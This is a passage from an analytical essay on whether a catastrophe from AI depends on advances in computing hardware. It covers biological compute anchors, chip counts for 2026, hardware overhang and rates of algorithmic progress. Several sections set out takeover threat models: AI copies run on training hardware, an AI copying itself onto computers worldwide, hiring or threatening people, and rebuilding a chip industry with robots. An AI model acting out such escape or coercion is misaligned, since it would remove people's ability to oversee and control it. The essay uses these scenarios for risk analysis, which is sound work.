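Some critics had noticed the weakness earlier. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), expected faster algorithmic progress and thought transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. Alexander also credits him with noticing that the report was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of distributions.

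For the medium-horizon anchor, a rough calculation starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 reaches 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2041 if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grows 10.7-fold. Crox got a similar answer, 2030, by putting the newer data into a version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which by itself moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The corrected inputs therefore account for the other 13 years or so of the shift to 2030.

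The corrected model's agreement with current opinion, which pleases Alexander, is weaker support than it seems, because current opinion is also a forecast and keeps changing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in 2026 that one of its members had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The data from 2020 to 2025 test how fast effective compute grows, but not how much of it transformative AI needs, which is the question the anchors were supposed to answer.

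### Where current models stand

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so there may well be larger runs by now. Developers often don't publish enough to confirm this, and for some models Epoch AI has to estimate the compute from test scores. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026, estimates that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was, if anything, a little high.

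In plain FLOP, training Grok 4 took 500 times the raw lifetime count of 10²⁴. Google's PaLM had already passed that count by 2022, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Grok 4's total is still only 1/20 of Cotra's adjusted lifetime median and 1/200,000 of the short-horizon anchor.

That comparison understates how far AI has come, because all the anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, Grok 4's training was worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. By this measure it has passed the lifetime anchor by a factor of 12. It hasn't passed any of the others:

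| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Shortfall of Grok 4 in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | passed |
| Short horizon | 10³² | about 800 times |
| Genome | 10³³ | about 8,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | about 250,000 times |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | about 80 million times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | about 800 billion times |

A defender of the precondition can point out that most of the amounts of computing in the table are still far away, and that part of the recent growth can't continue. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. It sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep up the pace. But if software efficiency kept tripling every year, it would close the short-horizon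 gap in a little over six years with no extra hardware. Software might not improve that fast, though, without more computing to test it on.

The larger anchors may also be too high. Alexander cites METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. In February 2026 the best models could complete tasks of several hours and were close to completing tasks of a full day. Tasks of that length fall within the medium-horizon range, yet the models' developers had used far less than 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to train them, even after adjusting for better algorithms.

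In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, suggested that a model might learn to write a whole essay by practicing one good next sentence at a time. If most long tasks break down like this, the model doesn't have to wait nine hours for each piece of feedback, and the medium-horizon anchor greatly overestimates the computing needed for training. The two kinds of horizon aren't identical, though. A model might finish a day's programming and still lack some ability that it can learn only from long experience. Alexander reports the AI Futures team's guess that AI needs a horizon of weeks or months before it can seriously improve itself.

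### Whether biology says anything about AI

Yudkowsky thought the method was mistaken, whatever numbers went into it. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's 1988 prediction. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected strong AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would match the brain. Such supercomputers arrived in 2008 without leading to strong AI.

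Yudkowsky says that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing an AI needs at that level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. He argues that the third can't be estimated from biology, because brains and AIs use computing in entirely different ways, and people don't know how the brain uses its computing or how the first AGI will use its own. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, and Yudkowsky sees no better reason to base a prediction on how many operations the brain performs.

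He also expected the estimate to be too high, because researchers keep learning and look for the cheapest approach. By 2050, he thought, they would surely have something better than training an entire brain-sized network on today's principles. He also thought Cotra's allowance for better algorithms was too small. He argued that, taken literally, it implied that someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go, with 8 to 16 times as much computing.

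In an exchange that Alexander quotes, Mark Xu answered that more computing helps each algorithm only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. An old method may be nearly as good as a new one on a small computer but far worse on a large one. This explains why the AlphaGo test fails even though hardware matters. But it also means that a single yearly rate of improvement leaves out much of what new algorithms do.

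Cotra defended the method by arguing that the alternatives are worse. She told Filan that people who extrapolate from how impressive AI seems can get almost any answer. One person counts the share of jobs that AI has automated, gets 0.1 percent and concludes that AGI is 1,000 years away, while another thinks AI has solved vision and language and needs only a few more years. Biological comparisons at least use something people can measure. They left Cotra with a range of roughly 10 to 80 years, which she thought was better than a range of one to 1,000. In the retrospective, Alexander adds that fixing a single input would have brought the forecast very close to today's, and that the extreme anchors barely matter, since keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result.

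That same month, a critic replied to Alexander that a rough estimate is useful only if each part is roughly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two will usually combine to an error of less than a factor of five, but one meaningless guess can ruin the total. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, which consists almost entirely of computing by nematodes that had no bearing on how humans evolved. The critic compared it to an economist's growth forecast that gave 10 percent to the Second Coming and 10 percent to the arrival of aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, people would distrust the other 80 percent.

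The critic also thought Alexander was wrong to deny that a paradigm shift had occurred. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, compared with a roughly hundredfold increase between earlier generations, yet AI progress sped up. Alexander considers this change too small to be the one Yudkowsky predicted.

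Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error in Cotra's forecast. His explanation has held up less well, because the error came mainly from an input that Cotra had included and could have set higher. The critic's point about meaningless guesses is sound, but it applies much more strongly to the evolution anchor than to the medium-horizon one, which is based on the behavior of real neural networks as well as on biology.

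The dispute matters more for predicting a year than for assessing the hardware precondition. Karnofsky argued that the method was for bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the exchange Alexander quotes, wrote that the anchors can serve as upper limits if researchers quickly find good algorithms for whatever computing they have. But premise 3 requires a lower limit, which none of the six anchors provides.

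## How much AI a catastrophe would need, and how much hardware exists

The brain and training estimates are for a single AI, but a catastrophe might require one AI or a great many. A single system might become far more capable than all of humanity and quickly defeat us. AIs that aren't much cleverer than a person might cause a catastrophe if so many were working at once that people lost control of events. People might also do enormous harm with a fairly modest system that stays under their control.

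Misuse needs the least hardware. According to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that continues, anyone with a good gaming PC will be able to run something close to today's leading models in about a year. The remaining obstacles to misuse are therefore the models' limits and the difficulty of the other steps in an attack. Polls from June and September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents, though polls about everyday incidents are weak evidence about rare and extreme ones.

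A defender of the precondition can reasonably answer that people using modest AI would be very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that the precondition was only meant to apply to AI taking control. But then the precondition is no reason to worry less about misuse.

### Cannell's 100 billion GPUs

In 2023 Jacob Cannell put numbers on the case of a single, vastly superhuman system. He was arguing against "foom", the idea that an AI could go from human level to far beyond humanity in hours or days and then destroy it. Suppose that the best possible AI design needs about 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts to match one person, and that an AI capable of this kind of takeover needs the brainpower of 10 billion people. Then the requirements are:

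10 billion × 10 GPUs = 100 billion GPUs

10 billion × 10 kilowatts = 100 terawatts

The world's power stations together generate about 3.5 terawatts on average, so Cannell concluded that nobody could build such a system any time soon. As he understood Yudkowsky's view, molecular machines would make computing a million times more efficient, which would lower the requirement to 100,000 GPUs and 100 megawatts. Cannell thinks such machines are mostly unrealistic.

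The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10 billion. One person replied that it was at least five orders of magnitude too high and that nobody would defend it. On this view, the equivalent of 10 million people would probably be enough, and a single AI could manage with far fewer because it would not waste effort coordinating people through a global economy. Another pointed out that most people, most of the time, are stacking shelves, driving or relaxing, and that in many important jobs no number of average people can replace an expert. Cannell agreed that 10 billion might be too high, but he was assuming that the AI's opponents would have plenty of computers and AI of their own.

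At Cannell's 10 GPUs per human-equivalent, 10 million human-equivalents would need 100 million GPUs and 100 gigawatts of power. Lowering his figure of 10 billion human-equivalents by five orders of magnitude leaves 100,000, which would need a million GPUs and one gigawatt.

Cannell then explained that his number was specifically for the intellectual work needed to invent a much better kind of computing hardware, which he thought was roughly comparable to all the work that has gone into today's chip industry. He said taking over the world would probably require less. His calculation is therefore a good argument against the idea that an AI could rapidly reinvent its own hardware, but it doesn't give the minimum hardware needed for a catastrophe.

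Cannell also asked his critics whether a rapid takeoff would still be possible if Moore's law had ended and neither hardware nor software could improve any further. One critic rejected only the assumption that capability per dollar had stopped improving, and expected superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI, mostly through better software. This critic compared Cannell to a bird enthusiast in 1900 who ruled out useful airplanes because birds were already so efficient. The two were partly using different definitions. By "superintelligence" the critic meant an AI significantly better than the best humans at every relevant intellectual task, which may take far less computing than 10 billion minds.

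Cannell gave a fuller hardware argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. To improve itself, an AI has to train a successor, and he supposed that each new level of ability takes ten times as much compute as the last. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the next level takes 10²⁷, or ten days of work by every high-end GPU in the world. The AI would struggle to get that many, since Cannell guessed that only a tenth were available to rent. Spreading one training run across the planet might also waste 90 to 99 percent of the GPUs' capacity.

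That was a serious obstacle in 2023, but it is much smaller now. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. That is most of the computing power Cannell allowed for the entire world, and a training run at this one site would not have to be spread across the planet.

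### Running copies on the training hardware

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky imagines a large population of human-level AIs, each able to do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Using the framework of Cotra's report, he concludes that whoever trained the first one could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 1,000 times as many workers as Intel or Google employs.

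The number of copies is:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per copy × seconds each copy runs)

Cotra's short-horizon anchor is 10³² FLOP, her model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. That much computation could therefore run about 300 million copies of the model for a year, in line with Karnofsky's total.

The training runs developers have carried out give far smaller numbers. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 could run about 16,000 copies of an AI for a year if each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If each needed 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, like the trillion-parameter language model in the earlier example, the same compute could run about 3 million.

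An online discussion titled *Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?* raised a related objection. After training a human-level AI, developers might have to spend huge sums on chips before they could run enough copies to make a difference, which would give everyone else some warning. A reply cited a forecasting model in which training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a working year, so the training hardware could run as many copies as anyone wanted. But if we assume Grok 4's training compute and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, the gap is less than five orders of magnitude, and the objection is much stronger.

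This makes the precondition awkward to defend. If training takes vastly more computing than exists today, the machines that eventually do it will be able to run an enormous population of AIs straight away. If it takes about as much as today's largest runs, the first population will be smaller, but developers already have the hardware to create it.

The count also assumes, among other things, that a larger training run doesn't greatly increase the compute needed to run each copy. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* gives a rule of thumb that running a model once takes about the square root of its training compute, though models vary a lot. By that rule, a model trained with 100 times as much compute takes ten times as much to run, so its training compute could run only ten times as many copies.

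Each copy also needs more computing if the model has to reason for a long time to reach human level. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* gives this as a reason to expect fewer simultaneous copies and a more expensive first human-level AI. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing, the same hardware can run only one percent as many.

The formula also ignores memory. Copies on the same machines can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own memory for its own work. If that private memory equals 1 percent of the model's size, a model with 100 trillion one-byte parameters needs a terabyte per copy. That would fill ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, so a million copies would need 10 million chips even if they required little computation. Cannell's figure is also ten chips per copy.

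However, AI copies may work much faster than people. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. A million instances at ten times human speed amount to 10 million human-equivalents. Even on two million H100s, about three times the largest site today, each human-equivalent would get only a fifth of a chip. That is plausibly enough by Byrnes's estimate of the brain's arithmetic, but it is one-fiftieth of what Cannell thought necessary.

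People also disagree about how many copies of an AI a takeover would need. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Karnofsky, describes human-level machines doing most of the world's thinking if the world's hardware could run tens or hundreds of billions of them. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's argument, calls his conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on such large numbers. It seems more likely that a takeover would need fewer copies, since groups with far less than majority support have seized control of countries, and copies of one AI might coordinate better than people do.

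The hardware used for training may matter only briefly. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a post about the size of the first AI population, argued that AGIs would spread to most of the world's compute within a few months unless the developer deliberately contained them. If so, it would be better to estimate the number of AIs from the world's total compute than from the training hardware.

### The chips that exist in 2026

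Epoch AI measures the world's hardware in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's top speed at eight-bit arithmetic with that of an H100 (*AI Chip Sales*). Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with eight-bit numbers.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and between 12 and 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Running all the chips sold, along with cooling and other equipment, would take about 30 gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to New York State's peak demand. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's output.

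There is no full count for the end of 2026, but Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity kept growing at that pace, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. That is fairly close to the 44 million or so implied by AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected 2.25-fold annual growth and 100 million by the end of 2027.

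The next table divides these totals by three possible numbers of chips per human-equivalent. One chip corresponds to Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, ten chips to Cannell's takeover calculation, and 1,000 to Cannell's estimate for one brain-sized model running alone. The first row is for OpenAI, which had the highest median estimate of any developer in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind.

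| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Human-equivalents at 1 chip each | At 10 chips | At 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 170,000 | 1,700 |
| World, running at end of 2025 | 16 million | 16 million | 1.6 million | 16,000 |
| World, sold by end of 2026 (rough estimate) | 50 million | 50 million | 5 million | 50,000 |

No column has enough hardware to run Cannell's 10 billion human-equivalents. At his figure of ten chips each, the 2026 hardware can run 5 million, which is 2,000 times too few. Money is as large an obstacle as power. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 100 billion GPUs needed would cost $5 quadrillion, which is more than 40 years of world output.

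The 2026 hardware could meet or nearly meet the smaller requirements. It could run 10 million human-equivalents if each needed one chip, and 5 million if each needed ten. It could easily run 100,000 at one or ten chips each, and 50,000 even at 1,000 chips each. Premise 3 therefore holds for a mind equal to 10 billion people, but for a population of a few hundred thousand it holds only if each AI needs hundreds of chips or more.

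Hardware can also be measured by how many copies of an existing model it can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, which were about 40 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Together they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. At ten tokens per second for each copy, that is between 50 million and 2 billion copies. The lower number is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are typical of long tasks done by AI agents, and the higher one is for requests with 8,000.

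These copies are not equivalent to people, because Kimi K2.6 can't do everything a person can. But if someone found a way to make a model of that size work at a human level at that speed, a little under half of the world's AI chips could have run at least 50 million copies of it in 2025. This estimate includes memory limits, which the brain-based estimates mostly leave out. Capacity for running agents also grew faster than total computing capacity, 4.6-fold compared with 2.6-fold in the same year.

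### More chips and better chips

Recent growth in hardware has come from both more chips and better ones. Epoch AI publishes quarterly sales estimates for each kind of chip, and adding them up for the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 gives the following:

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2 times |
| H100-equivalents sold | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9 times |
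| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.4 times |
| Estimated cost of the chips | $29 billion | $51 billion | 1.8 times |

Nearly all the growth came from better chips rather than more chips, but the better chips also cost more. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100 and costs around $37,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. Compute per dollar rose only 1.6-fold, so growth came about equally from higher spending and from more compute per dollar.

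Chip quality improved unusually fast that year because Nvidia was switching to a new generation. Over the long run, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, or grown about 1.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). AI 2027 forecasts a similar split, with chip efficiency growing 1.35-fold a year and production 1.65-fold.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. The H100, released in 2022, does 17 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, and Epoch AI finds that the newest generation continues the trend. Dettmers has a better case that developers have used up most of the easy gains from doing arithmetic on shorter numbers. Epoch AI agrees that this was true by 2025.

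Computing hardware has already advanced a great deal, if that means more and better silicon chips. Cannell put the world's supply at under a million high-end GPUs in 2023, and the estimate for the end of 2026 is about 50 times that. This is much more than the tenfold growth that someone in 2023 might have thought necessary before AI became dangerous. An advance to a new physical basis for computing has not happened.

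Growth may not continue at this rate. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the industry's total. Once the leading developers can't increase their share any further, growing fourfold a year would require the world's AI spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. A defender who thinks a catastrophe needs another 2,000-fold increase in hardware could therefore be waiting a long time, but a twofold or threefold increase could come within about a year.

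### The argument from hardware overhang

Some people concerned about AI risk once used the idea of a hardware overhang to argue for building AI sooner. Like Sandberg, they reasoned that an early AI would need most of the available hardware, so no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of powerful AIs, and people would have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving quickly.

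Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that developers should stop trying to build superhuman AI, answer this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual by human standards but far too quick for other animals to adapt to. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing might still be smart enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs that think much faster than people. They also point out that if training is the main limit, an overhang appears as soon as training ends, because the same hardware can then run copies of the AI. They doubt that releasing smarter and smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach anyone how to make them safe.

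The point about training is the strongest of these because it follows from the same arithmetic as Karnofsky's argument and needs no assumption about thresholds, though its strength depends on how much more computing it takes to train an AI than to run it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman went on to build far more hardware, which makes his reason look insincere. It also points to a flaw in his argument, since building AI sooner keeps the overhang small only if the supply of hardware doesn't grow in response. ChatGPT's success set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023.

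Very little of this hardware is idle. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Someone could cite this to defend the argument, but chips already in use can also be part of an overhang. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest was running other software, such as smaller companies' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. If much more capable software appeared, the owners of those chips could switch many of them to it and would have a strong financial reason to do so.

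### Supply chains and logistics

A separate objection is that enough computing would not by itself give an AI power over the world. An AI depends on people to maintain its machines and operate the power stations that supply them, so if it attacked civilization, it might destroy the industries that kept it running. Critics of fast takeover scenarios argue that developing a technology to free an AI from these supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments, if it is possible at all. They think the success of game-playing programs has misled people about this, because a program can lose a million games of Go with little consequence, while failed physical experiments use up time and materials.

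Supply chains would also limit how quickly an AI could get more computing hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Better software could not produce millions of new chips within a few weeks, so an AI acting on that timescale would have to use existing chips.

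One commenter replied to this objection online that an AI wouldn't need its own supply chain at first. It could earn or steal money, copy itself onto computers around the world, and hire, persuade or threaten people into working for it. To show how little it might need, the commenter imagined that everyone had died and left behind one AI as capable as von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could salvage more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI. Solar cells can last 30 years, and the AI would have all the time it needed to rebuild a simple chip industry.

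The critic answered that the power grid would fail within days. That would be a serious problem for data centers, but a chip with its own solar panel wouldn't need the grid. The claim that one chip is enough is more doubtful. A data-center chip that draws 1,000 watts day and night needs batteries and about five kilowatts of solar panels, roughly what fits on the roof of a house. If each mind needs 1,000 chips, the story has to start with a working solar farm, a data center, and far more than two robots to look after them.

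The critic argued that before taking over, an AI would have to automate enough of the economy to do without people, which would take months or years and give people a chance to catch it. The critic didn't claim that a takeover was impossible. The argument is a reason to expect a slower takeover and to invest in ways of monitoring and controlling AI, but it doesn't mean that computing hardware has to advance first. Such an AI would have to wait for robots, factories and power supplies, which people may well build for their own reasons.

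## How far better software can replace hardware

Premise 4 is that better software can't close the gap between the compute a dangerous AI needs and the compute that exists. Whether this is true depends on how fast software improvements reduce the compute needed. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. In the data that Crox reviewed, it fell about threefold per year.

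Suppose that some task needs a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that better software cuts this requirement by a factor of 3 each year. The task would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 10²⁴, a hundredth of the original amount, after log 100 ÷ log 3 = 4.2 years. With chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s running at 20 percent of capacity for 100 days, the developer would need about 58,000 chips today and about 580 after 4.2 years.

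The same progress can also show up as better performance from a fixed amount of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both ways. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses cases like this to calculate that software improved by 2× to 5× a year.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

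The best-known estimate is from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They fitted a formula relating compute, date and performance to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this, the true rate could be much faster or slower than estimated, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating.

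A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track the smallest training run that reaches it. An online analysis did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, sorting them by score on an index of ten benchmarks. The training compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and 57 a year in a weighted average, but the factor for single levels ranged from 2 to 30,000.

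A critic objected that the high figures came from starting with models such as Grok 3, whose developer was widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to compensate for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model would look like great progress. The analyst removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, which lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. They still disagreed about how reliable the method was, but the analyst's overall estimate was 20× a year, and the critic forecast that the compute needed for a particular score would fall about 13-fold in the next year.

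These higher rates describe catching up with what another developer has already done. Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the earlier model BERT while using 3 percent as much training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, which DistilBERT depended on.

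The online analysis also counted gains that the 2024 paper had excluded. Developers now do a lot of training after the main run, including teaching models to reason at length before they answer. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Part of this gain comes from using more inference compute, so it isn't purely a saving.

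| Yearly rate | Basis | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | Ho and colleagues, main training run only | 4.4 years |
| 6× | Main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Ho's current best guess, all training | 2 years |
| 16× | Catching up, median | 1.7 years |
| 57× | Catching up, weighted average | 1.1 years |

Ho gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, but admits that his guess might be different on another day.

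### Frontier models on a gaming card

The effect of software also shows in what people can run on one cheap machine. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best freely downloadable "open" models that fit on a single gaming card. It counted models of up to 28 billion parameters as fitting on the RTX 4090, and up to 40 billion on its successor, the RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500.

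| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score from several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The index includes the two tests above it, so the four results are not independent. The newer card also has a third more memory than the older one, so hardware accounts for a little of the progress.

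Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models of any size were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which are harder to train for. If the lag for models that run on gaming cards grew in the same proportion, it would be roughly 11 to 22 months. Epoch AI itself puts the lag for open models of any size at an average of four months on its general index, as of May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October.

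Small models have kept improving since the 2025 comparison. In April, *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium setting on Artificial Analysis' index. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier. But on a test that rewards factual knowledge and penalizes made-up answers, the small model scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, and longer reasoning doesn't supply the missing ones.

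In August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that a newer model of the same size, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored only one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro on the index. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, about 63 times as many as the Qwen model. The Qwen model's 27 billion parameters are just within Epoch AI's limit for an RTX 4090.

Training such a model takes far more computation than running it at home. Training requires about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 27 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at full speed would take about 600 years to do this. The gaming-card results are therefore strong evidence about how little hardware it takes to use a known ability, but weak evidence about how little it takes to create a new one.

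### What the progress consists of

Byrnes doubts that the usual rates reflect a steady stream of better algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he starts with three estimates that seem to confirm each other. One is the eight-month halving time. Another is a 2025 guess by Amodei of about 4× a year, and the last is a 3× yearly fall in the computing needed to run a model of fixed quality. He thinks they measure quite different things, and he divides the progress into five parts:

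- Better learning algorithms. The largest improvement was the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models have used since about 2018. Another came in 2022, when developers corrected the balance between model size and training data. Byrnes thinks that everything else adds up to perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
- Methods that let models handle long texts. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
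- Optimizations for particular hardware. These might speed up a careless first version 20-fold, but they have a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than 100 percent busy.
- Better data, including work by paid experts and the outputs of larger models.
- Changes that add abilities and don't simply save compute, such as training models to reason at length.

A rate of 4× a year for seven years would mean a 16,000-fold improvement, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and utilization drops from 60 percent to 40 because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then restore it to 60. The developer might call that a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but anyone who also counts the new chips at 60 percent utilization has counted the same gain twice. Some readers replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Byrnes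 has never trained a language model and admits it feels strange to lecture Amodei about this.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a small language model for $73. The model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from learning algorithms and 2.5× from optimizations. The three software factors multiply to 100, or a little under 2× a year. He chose these factors to see whether his account could fit the total, and did not measure them.

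In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge makes the stronger claim that better data accounts for most of the progress credited to algorithms. Ho finds much of this convincing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Their algorithms don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Meanwhile, developers have spent billions of dollars replacing raw web pages with carefully filtered text and material written for the tasks they care about.

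Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year. At that rate, reducing the compute needed from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about ten years.

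Results from small experiments might not apply to large models. A small network has little capacity, so low-quality text in its training data does more harm, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to training recipes also mattered mostly because they stopped large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show.

If data is the main source of progress, premise 4 is weaker in the short run, because filtering text better doesn't require new chips. But most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how far developers can filter it. A stronger model can generate more data, but somebody has to build that model first.

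### Improvements that need large computers

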